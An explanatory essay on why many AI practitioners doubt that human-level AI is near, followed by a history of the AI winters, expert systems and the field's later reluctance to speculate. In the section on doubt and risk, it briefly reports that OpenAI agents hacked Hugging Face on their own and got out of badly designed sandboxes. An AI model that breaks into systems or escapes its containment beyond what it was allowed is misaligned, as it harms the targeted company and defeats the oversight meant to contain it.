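# Why many AI practitioners doubt that human-level AI is near, and how past AI winters shaped that doubt

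## What do sceptical AI practitioners doubt?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do with their minds, such as hold a conversation, prove a theorem or find a way through a cluttered room. The field got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and many of its researchers have long wanted to build a machine with the full range of human abilities. Some now expect that machine within a year or two, others expect it decades from now, and at least one of the field's best-known figures thinks it is centuries away. Several of these doubters invented methods that the industry still uses, so their doubt does not come from ignorance of the technology.

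### Terms

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly everything a person can do, at least as well. Writers define the boundary differently depending on their question, and their answers vary accordingly. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) discusses a forecast about AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A machine could meet that standard without being able to do physical tasks such as changing a nappy. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarises the views of the researcher Ege Erdil, who uses two thresholds. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that runaway progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for "full automation" is 2040, meaning he thinks it is equally likely to arrive before or after then.

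Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the industry's usual name for AI that can handle a similar range of tasks to a person, unlike a program that only plays chess or filters spam.

A practitioner is someone who builds or researches AI systems or robots, as distinct from an investor, an executive or an outside commentator. These groups overlap in practice, because some practitioners start companies. Two of the most prominent doubters have their own firms, built on approaches that compete with the ones they criticise, so it makes sense to examine their arguments as well as their reputations.

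An AI winter is a period when funding and enthusiasm for AI fall sharply because the technology has not met expectations, as happened in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. Hype means public claims that exaggerate what a technology can do or is likely to do soon. Companies can hype products that work, so the presence of hype doesn't show whether a technology is good.

The chatbots of 2023 mostly answered one message at a time. As of December 2026, the leading systems work as agents that carry out long jobs on a computer, writing and running code and using other software. The commentator Dan Williams recounts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that in November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

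### Rodney Brooks

Rodney Brooks, whom Tim Fernholz profiled in the New York Times article *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, is the best-known doubter among roboticists. He grew up in Australia, began graduate study in AI in January 1976 and later led MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In the 1980s he noticed that insects, with hardly any brain, move around far better than the robots of the day, and he stopped trying to control every aspect of a robot's behaviour through code. He co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner brought robots into ordinary homes.

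He has also built the kind of robot he now criticises. His MIT group started building humanoids in 1992, and one of his later companies, Rethink Robotics, sold factories thousands of robots with a human-like upper body. Anthony Jules, who runs Brooks's present company, Robust.AI, told Fernholz that the current craze for humanoids is "kind of his fault". Robust.AI makes automated carts for warehouses.

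On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a set of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than", meaning that the event will not happen before a given year and may never happen. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in July 2026, restates the ones still open. They include a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, no earlier than 2048. For a robot that understands the existence of human beings as a six-year-old does, his prediction is "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that on the whole he was a little too optimistic, and calls himself a realist, although many readers thought the original list was pessimistic.

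### Five separate claims

Someone who says that human-level AI is not near may mean any of these:

1. Current methods will not reach human level however far companies scale them, that is, however much computing power, data and size they add to largely the same design.
2. Physical skill will lag far behind skill with language and code.
3. Impressive demonstrations take many years to become reliable products.
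4. Confident dates for human-level AI are worthless.
5. Human-level AI is impossible.

These doubts rest on different evidence, so a discovery that refuted one might not refute the others. They are easy to confuse because the same person often holds two or three of them.

Yann LeCun is the clearest example of a sceptic who doubts the current method, the large language model. These models, which underlie today's chatbots and agents, are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, and they produce answers by predicting one word after another. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, and built the convolutional neural network, which phone cameras and medical scanners still use. After twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta, he left to start AMI Labs, for which he raised a reported $1 billion, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina,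 2026). In October he told an audience in Seoul that large language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that drives itself under all conditions. He wants to build "world models", systems that learn physical regularities and causes and use them to predict what an action will lead to. His decision to raise so much money for another approach suggests he thinks machines can eventually reach human-level AI.

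LeCun attributes the clumsiness of robots to the wrong method, but a roboticist can accept the method and blame a shortage of data instead. Ken Goldberg, quoted in Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*, points out that a video of a person doing something does not reveal the detailed motions, and that going from a flat image to three dimensions is generally very hard. Language models started with a vast stock of existing text. Nobody had a comparable stock of recorded grips, pushes and slips, so companies are making one. Some have people steer robot arms remotely, and others have simulated robots practise in a virtual world, where friction and soft materials never behave quite as they do in reality. Someone who accepts this explanation could still expect language models to outperform every living programmer.

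Practitioners disagree about how long the physical lag will last. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a few years away, and fewer than five. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, questions how much the comparison with human hands matters, since a general-purpose robot could be worth its cost with less dexterity. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. He still keeps his median for full automation at 2040, so his late date apparently does not depend on robots remaining incapable of such jobs.

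In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who spent about five years at Tesla, called the gap between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines" (quoted by a reader in the discussion thread *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*). A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine. Reaching 99% adds a second and 99.9% a third, and each new nine takes as much work as the one before. Karpathy reckoned that the team got through two or three nines in his years at Tesla. Small differences in reliability matter because errors accumulate over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finishes a ten-step job without a mistake only about 35% of the time, compared with about 90% if it gets each step right 99% of the time.

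In the same interview, reported by Fortune (2025), Karpathy said "The models are amazing" but "They still need a lot of work." He later reversed his position, at least on code. According to the Chinese article *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), he wrote in December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, had largely stopped writing code by hand by March, and joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May. His reversal is strong evidence against a blanket rule that products trail demonstrations by a decade, but weaker evidence about cars or robots, because a programmer can test faulty code and discard it before it does harm. The Decoder reports that Karpathy also advised watching the models "like a hawk" wherever the code matters, so human oversight supplies some of the reliability the models lack.

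Self-driving cars show the slower pattern. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks recalled a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of the Waymo robot taxi in 2012. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, and the one he took the night before he wrote the post dropped him off in the wrong place.

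Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, extends the argument from products to whole economies. He expects AI's effects to be slow, but he does not assume that its methods will stall. In a July 2026 conference address, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also said that people should take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that it could upset his framework.

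The complaint about confident dates is aimed at forecasters, but taken strictly it would also apply to Brooks, since "no earlier than 2048" is a confident date in one direction. He distrusts other people's dates but is willing to give his own. A milder version, that nobody knows how fast progress will go, has support even among people who are unlikely to think that current methods have run out. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research and that it is hard to predict exactly how much this would speed up progress. Erdil is similarly cautious, giving odds and a median instead of a single year.

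A good objection to the strict form is that a predicted date is still informative if readers know how to correct it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Reading their "six months" as anywhere from six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

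Few practitioners claim that human-level AI is impossible, judging by what prominent doubters say and do rather than by a head count. Brooks is as sceptical as any of them. He doubts the dexterity of humanoids and the speed of deployment, and in 2023 he also wrote that large language models "are not the foundation for generally intelligent systems", as Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) records. Yet he told Fernholz that he plans a book on why people will not create intelligence artificially for another 300 years, which does not rule it out. He also dislikes the label AGI because, in his view, the field was working toward general intelligence all along. The claim of impossibility also faces a difficulty, because the brain is a physical object that already produces human-level intelligence. Anyone who thinks that no machine ever could must explain what a brain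 has that a machine cannot be given. Williams argues that responsible sceptics must not assume some mysterious mechanism of this kind.

### Doubt about dates and concern about risk

Sceptics who are relaxed about AI's dangers need not be relaxed because they expect human-level AI late. Yann LeCun holds both views. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, though Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, are both deeply worried about AI. When OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026, LeCun responded that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were badly designed. That is an opinion about engineering and supervision, and whether it is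 right does not depend on when human-level AI arrives.

Erdil puts the chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 at 20%, but he still thinks society needs to plan for it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him on Patel's podcast, puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that this is not a huge difference and that society needs a sensible plan in either case. As with insurance, a one-in-five chance of an upheaval on that scale is ample reason to prepare, and a later date mainly allows more time to do so. Similarly, *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated research, because its signatories cannot say how fast that research would move. Concern of this sort has spread well beyond campaigners. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers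 sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

Brooks worries about machines that are not capable enough. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot because it may fall on them.

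## What were the AI winters, and what caused them?

When Rodney Brooks began graduate study in AI in January 1976, the field's founders had already missed the first of their own deadlines. Researchers usually describe the AI winters as part of a cycle in which scientists promise too much, funders lose patience, and money and talent leave until a new idea draws them back. That account is partly right, but funders also cut AI funding for reasons that had little to do with the field's results. The field's main professional group nearly tripled in size during one supposed winter, and one part of the industry collapsed mostly because a cheaper product appeared.

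People use the term "AI winter" to mean different things. In a discussion that AIhub (2020) published, Oskar von Stryk pointed out that it can refer to a cooling of overheated expectations, a fall in funding or a lack of progress. Any of these can happen without the others. Steve Hanson, another participant, thought the term usually meant a fall in funding.

### The early promises

Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, singles out a 1958 paper by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in formal logic. They predicted that "within ten years a digital computer" would be "the world's chess champion", would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" and would "write music". They added that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

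The mathematician Richard Bellman called these statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that responsible scientists had a duty to alert society's leaders to developments "only a decade off". Garvey thinks the predictions also served as a pitch for funding. The Pentagon had just set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, later renamed DARPA, which would give Simon, Newell and other pioneers unprecedented levels of support. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after the predicted deadline.

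Simon's predictions became bolder. In 1960 he expected machines to be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years", as quoted in the historian Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. Simon thought more people would then work as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout drives an elephant) and fewer as scientists and executives, so he already supposed that machines would take over professional work before manual work. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", which meant by 1985.

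Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in his 1967 book *Computation* that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "substantially be solved". In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", but Minsky maintained that the magazine had misquoted him. Simon's forecast is a better example of a founder's failed prediction because he published it himself.

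Serious scientists talked like this partly because early successes had made them optimistic. Haigh adds a financial reason. AI had almost nothing to sell in its first decades, so the field depended on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, recalled that researchers who had promised DARPA too much in one proposal felt unable to promise less in the next, "so they promised more". Publicity made the problem worse, as it did in 1958 for the perceptron, an early neural network.

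### Machine translation and the Pentagon

Machine translation was the first to lose its funding. In a 1954 demonstration, a computer translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. American officials wanted to read Soviet documents quickly, so government agencies funded a decade of research. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, concluded that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people. Funding dried up after about $20 million had been spent. ALPAC compared the machines with the human translators the agencies could hire instead, so even a very poor result did not mean that machine translation had no future.

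Politics had more to do with DARPA's change of course. In the 1960s the agency gave large sums to a few laboratories and let them choose their own problems. In 1969, amid public anger over Vietnam and the military's influence on universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. It limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Haigh describes a similar restriction on DARPA itself in 1973. Neither measure targeted AI in particular, but AI researchers now had to explain what theorem provers and block-stacking robots could do for the armed forces.

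DARPA's speech programme shows how a project could lose support even when its technology did fairly well. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran its computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to machines that could understand continuous speech. He wanted them to handle a 10,000-word vocabulary and any speaker. His advisers recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room and a limited number of speakers. Five years later HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, came close to the agreed goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test it, and some DARPA managers decided the programme had failed. The agency ended it without the planned second phase. Two researchers from the Carnegie Mellon project later founded Dragon Systems, which released a dictation program for continuous speech in 1997.

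### Lighthill's argument

In Britain, the damage came from a single 1973 report by Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician with no background in AI. The Science Research Council had asked him to review the field. Haigh writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but he thought the work meant to join them had failed, above all the attempt to build robots with general abilities. He expected that work to disappear within 25 years.

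His main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. AI programs of the time solved problems largely by searching through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If a robot has ten possible actions at every step, there are 1,000 possible three-step plans, ten billion ten-step plans, and 10²⁰ twenty-step plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second, far more than an AI laboratory could manage in 1973, would get through the three-step plans in a thousandth of a second, the ten-step plans in just under three hours, and the twenty-step plans in about three million years.

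Faster hardware helps surprisingly little. The speaker in a keynote published on Dreamsongs recalled that researchers of the period knew they could solve only "toy" problems. He estimated that his current home computer was ten thousand times as fast as the machine they used. In the example above, that speedup lets the robot plan only four more steps in the same time.

Rules of thumb help much more. If they let the robot discard seven of its ten options at each step, a twenty-step plan leaves 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences, and the search takes about an hour. Lighthill knew this, but he complained that people had to work out the rules separately for each kind of problem, so the useful knowledge came from the programmer and did not carry over to the next task.

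John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) reprints McCarthy's recollection of the debate. Lighthill had argued that if AI were any good, it would have produced more applications by then. McCarthy answered that physicists had studied turbulence, a subject in Lighthill's own field, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. He was "completely floored" when Lighthill said it was time to give up on turbulence too. Other researchers kept studying turbulence and made considerable advances.

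The turbulence example answers the complaint about slow progress well, but it doesn't address the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy also said that AI researchers had recognised that problem from the beginning, but recognising it did not solve it. A better answer came in the 1990s, when, as Menzies describes, researchers used partly random search to handle logical theories orders of magnitude larger than before. Lighthill was largely right about the methods he reviewed, but he wrongly treated their limits as a forecast for the whole field.

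### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

After the report, the British government stopped supporting AI in nearly all its universities. Many histories group this with the American cuts as a first AI winter, lasting from 1974 to 1980. Haigh thinks this winter never happened, at least not to the field as a whole.

Haigh's best evidence in the Communications of the ACM column is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the computer scientists' society ACM. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It grew roughly 23% a year during the supposed winter, compared with about 19% a year in the four years before it. ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also looked at how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in a large collection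 of English texts. Its use stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually call a golden age, and then rose steadily through the 1970s. He suggests that the winter is so well remembered because the laboratories that lost DARPA money were the famous ones, whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

Membership is a weak measure of funding, though, and most people use "winter" to mean a loss of funding. A computer scientist could join SIGART without ever receiving a grant. Moravec recalled that some people at DARPA wanted to teach AI researchers "a lesson" and that they cut contracts worth two million dollars a year "to almost nothing". Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's who became a leading AI researcher at Stanford, called it the "end of Eden". The damage in Britain is even harder to dismiss. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) describes "dark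 ages" from which the country's AI took ten years to recover.

The National Research Council supports Haigh on the important point that DARPA's funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", even though researchers there felt constrained by the agency's demands for interim reports and tangible results. The agency did move funds out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, where engineers had built the well-known mobile robot Shakey. Haigh overstates his case only if his title means that nobody suffered. The 1970s brought a real winter to Britain and to particular American projects, while the big laboratories faced a more demanding funder and the number of people interested in AI kept climbing.

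### Expert systems

AI became a business through expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. Lighthill had complained that programs needed knowledge of a particular domain, and Feigenbaum reasoned that people could supply that knowledge and sell the result. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake to the rule behind it and asked the specialist for a correction. A separate piece of software, the inference engine, selected the rules that applied to a case and chained them together. Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections, and offered the rest as a shell that others could fill with their own rules.

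The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker DEC. DEC's customers ordered machines with many optional parts, and someone had to check that the parts would work together. A rule might add a cabinet if the order included a disk drive and the existing cabinet had no free space. The first version had 480 rules. DEC estimated that XCON and a companion program saved it over $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

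Expert systems were expensive to maintain because their rules had to change whenever products or practices did. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. If each cost $200,000 a year, a generous guess for the time, the total was about $12 million. DEC could afford that, but a company with a smaller problem to solve often could not, especially since a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Customers who had bought software to replace experts found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. McCarthy called the systems "brittle" because a small change in knowledge could make one obsolete.

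Writing the rules was also slow. Mycin took twenty person-years to produce 475 rules, according to a passage quoted in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's 2002 history of DARPA's AI programme. At that rate, a system of 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. The researcher Doug Lenat accepted a similar amount of work for Cyc, a project to write down everyday common sense, which he estimated would take 2,000 person-years. He hoped that Cyc would then know enough to learn the rest by reading, but it never reached that point.

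Many start-ups sold tools for building expert systems, and several sold Lisp machines. These were expensive computers with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. The hardware firms were vulnerable from the start because a maker of specialised chips has to stay ahead of the ordinary computer industry, which has far more customers to pay for each new generation.

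### Japan and the Strategic Computing programme

Government funding enlarged the boom, and fear of Japan prompted much of that funding. In 1981 the Japanese trade ministry presented its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan worth about $500 million to develop new kinds of computer and AI software. Feigenbaum praised the plan in an invited speech in Tokyo. According to Garvey, he then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the danger it posed. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book calling for a large American programme in response. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, so he had an interest in the outcome. The Japanese project had no plans for commercial products, and one of its major goals was to help computers handle the Japanese language. In a review of the book, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum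 remarked that Simon and Newell had announced much the same achievements a quarter-century earlier.

Governments acted on the warning anyway. Britain started its Alvey programme, and Europe started a research scheme called ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a programme with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years and three military goals: a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. According to the National Research Council, total federal funding for AI research, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

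DARPA's plan depended on every part succeeding at once. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 rules a second. DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that would run 12,000 a second, assuming that faster computers were the main thing missing.

### The 1984 panel

That August, the American AI society held a panel on "the dark ages of AI" at its annual meeting in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the panel's transcript, shows that Drew McDermott of Yale, who opened the session, gave its famous warning. An archived 2014 copy of the encyclopedia entry *AI winter* credits the warning to Roger Schank and Minsky, but the transcript shows that Minsky was not on the panel.

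McDermott described "deep unease" among researchers with more than about four years in the field. In his worst case for the next five years, Strategic Computing would collapse because the vehicles failed to roll, the Japanese government would leave computing, every start-up would fail, big companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said that "some" already called this the AI winter, by analogy with nuclear winter. He also said that he did not think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was very likely, which people who cite him as a prophet tend to leave out.

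Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He said large companies were staffing new AI groups with people who had little training in the subject. When those groups disappointed, he predicted, the companies' presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department, and research would lose its funding. He considered press coverage "completely and utterly irrelevant". Ten years earlier, a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He now admitted that he had not done it and might not manage it in fifty.

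John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted the whole chain of reasoning. He considered four mistaken expectations that customers might have, such as that every project would succeed or that a finished system would never make an error. In each case, he thought disappointed customers would become better informed and carry on, as long as a reasonable share of the systems proved useful. An audience member objected that companies with serious money at stake did have high hopes. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble.

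Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among expert-system and AI hardware companies soon, and thought government funding would probably increase. When asked whether the agency might drop AI projects again, as it had dropped speech research in the 1970s, he put the chances at "nil".

### The bust

Ohlander was right about the companies, and for several years about the money too. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could run Lisp about as well at a much lower price. AI's customers no longer needed special hardware to use it, though AI itself had not got any worse that year.

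The start-ups also caused some of their own troubles. Phillips, who interviewed more than twenty people with ties to these firms, found academic founders with little management experience, companies that could not decide whether they sold products or consulting, and software that was incompatible with clients' existing computers. Many firms also missed the shift to personal computers. They had let the press and their customers expect too much, but many would have struggled even if they had made modest claims.

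Haigh draws a comparison with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. They too began as a bold academic idea whose practicality was disputed, and university researchers and start-ups brought them to market at around the same time. Despite the ambitious claims made for the technology, database companies such as Oracle thrived because their customers could use the product without employing rare specialists.

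Strategic Computing ran into technical trouble. The fast computers arrived, but *ARPA and SCI* explains that expert systems could not use them. Adding rules increased the number of combinations the software had to consider, and nobody found a practical way to write down everything a specialist knows. The experimental vehicles were slow, and small differences in roads or scenery confused them. DARPA abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987 and gradually moved its computing money to scientific problems such as weather modelling. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed.

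Federal spending on AI nevertheless rose again in 1988, from $257 million to $274 million, although DARPA's share for basic research fell from $44 million to $36 million. The government therefore cut back after the first commercial failures. Most of the events Drew McDermott had described happened, though they took slightly longer than his five-year timetable and some start-ups survived.

Haigh estimates in Communications of the ACM that the slump lasted two decades. By 2010, English texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Attendance at the main American AI conference had levelled off by 1995, far below its mid-1980s high. The slump was not worldwide, since South Korean funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

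The technology also kept improving, so the 1990s hardly count as an AI winter if the term means a lack of progress. The number of American patents related to AI grew from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because the patent office changed its rules. Much of the work went into larger products whose sellers did not mention AI. A planning system from Strategic Computing organised transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and DARPA's director said that it repaid thirty years of the agency's investment in AI within months, though that may reflect the cost of moving an army more than the merits of AI.

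Hype, cheap workstations and rules that would not scale explain much of the failure of expert systems, but in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008), the computer scientist James Hendler put more weight on the cuts to basic research during the 1970s. In his view, companies in the 1980s were selling ideas that public money had paid for years before. When they needed new ideas to make their systems less brittle, too few were being developed. Hendler held that the field could avoid another winter if it acted in time.

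A shortage of that kind takes time to appear. Schank told the 1984 panel that a doctorate in his laboratory took five to six years, and a new method then takes more years to become a product, so a delay of five to ten years between a cut and its effects is reasonable. The dates fit loosely, since cuts made between 1973 and 1976 would have done most harm between about 1978 and 1986, just before the bust. A DARPA representative had also told Schank that the agency had more research money than researchers to give it to, as one would expect if the field had trained too few people a decade earlier.

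SIGART's growth in those same years counts against Hendler's explanation, though society members are not necessarily trained researchers, and the start-ups had hired many of the people the universities lacked. More money for rule-based programs might not have helped anyway, if their limits were as deep as *ARPA and SCI* suggests. Neural networks, which the leading AI textbooks of the 1980s ignored or dismissed, revived AI in the 2010s. Researchers had worked on them through the winter under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition.

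## How did the winters change what researchers say about the future?

In 1984, Drew McDermott described a worst case in which researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Many did, and over the following decades much of the field also stopped talking publicly about where its work might lead. The people who argue about human-level AI today trained when that silence was common, or reacted against it.

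### New names for old work

Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that companies in the 1990s sold the idea behind expert systems as "business logic". Development groups inside large firms could no longer expect the AI label to win them resources or respect. Neural-network researchers promoted their work as machine learning, deep learning or big data. John Markoff reported in *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (New York Times, 2005) that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". He was writing at a hopeful moment, just after five robots had navigated a 132-mile course in the Nevada desert.

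Stigma explains only part of the renaming. IBM's speech recognition group, which trained statistical models on huge amounts of text, never considered its work AI, even in the 1970s, when DARPA was funding speech recognition as AI research. The group had little sympathy for AI researchers' attempts to write down human knowledge as rules. Its director, Fred Jelinek, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Neural-network researchers also felt out of place in AI societies, whose leading members preferred logic and symbols. They had their own conference from 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI conference.

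In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few accepted. That same year IBM used "artificial intelligence" in its branding for Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so the label can't have put everyone off by then. The specialists probably declined largely because they already had their own community. The label can also fall out of use because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2006, people stop calling a technology AI once it is useful and common.

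The term "artificial intelligence" has since come back into use, and Haigh now has the opposite complaint. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that selling large language models under that name leads customers to expect abilities the models lack.

### Leaving the future to philosophers

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the ethics and safety chapter of a panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the society that had hosted McDermott's warning under an earlier name. They write that the field promised too much, went through several winters and lost the respect of other computer scientists. In their account, even many machine learning researchers then avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and stressed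 the rigor of their statistics. The community "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future", and outsiders such as Bostrom did so instead.

Conitzer and Russell think this history also split the people who worried about AI. One group asked what would happen if machines became more capable than people in every respect, but academic researchers disliked futurism. Another group studied existing harms, such as unfair discrimination by risk-assessment algorithms. Academic researchers gave this second group somewhat more support, and it soon had its own conferences.

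Conitzer and Russell are both senior insiders, and neither was neutral. For the claim about philosophers, they cite Conitzer's own 2016 essay, which asked where the philosophical scrutiny of AI was, and Russell had argued publicly for years that the field should take long-term risks seriously. But others noticed a similar change much earlier. In a 1991 paper that Haigh quotes, Rodney Brooks complained of "a retreat into specialized subproblems" and wrote, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky likewise complained that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains" and neglected its deepest long-range goals. Brooks and Minsky were talking about what researchers worked on, while Conitzer and Russell were talking about what researchers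 were willing to discuss. The two probably go together, since few people will speculate about a goal that nobody around them is pursuing.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known expression of this attitude came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said the problem might arise in hundreds or thousands of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it now.

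His reasons were technical, and he did not mention the winters. He said translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated much worse than people, who could read only a small fraction of it in a lifetime. He concluded that people must learn by a very different method and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

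Ng kept returning to the comparison. In March 2016 he told a conference that he did not object to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). A year later he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that people were using talk of evil AI to whitewash a more serious issue, job losses.

Ng was willing to talk about the future. At the 2016 conference he predicted that deep learning would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested that governments might pay people to study. His remark "Hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands" was also a forecast, even though he added "I don't know." A strict rule against speculation would have excluded it along with Bostrom's scenarios. In practice, the norm seems to have mainly restrained people who said AI might become very powerful, rather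 than those who said it would not.

The Mars comparison also assumes that preparation can wait until the problem is close. Two writers had disputed this a few months earlier in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did, but thought that making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination. If that preparation takes 30 years and human-level AI is 40 years away, the work has to start within ten years.

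Ng's stronger point was that he did not know what useful work anyone could do so early, and many of his colleagues seem to have agreed. The blog Slate Star Codex discussed a survey that asked AI experts how valuable work on the risk from AI with badly chosen goals was, compared with other problems in the field. For work done at that time, 41% answered "less valuable" and 22% "much less valuable", although many accepted the basic argument that the risk existed.

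### Etzioni's poll
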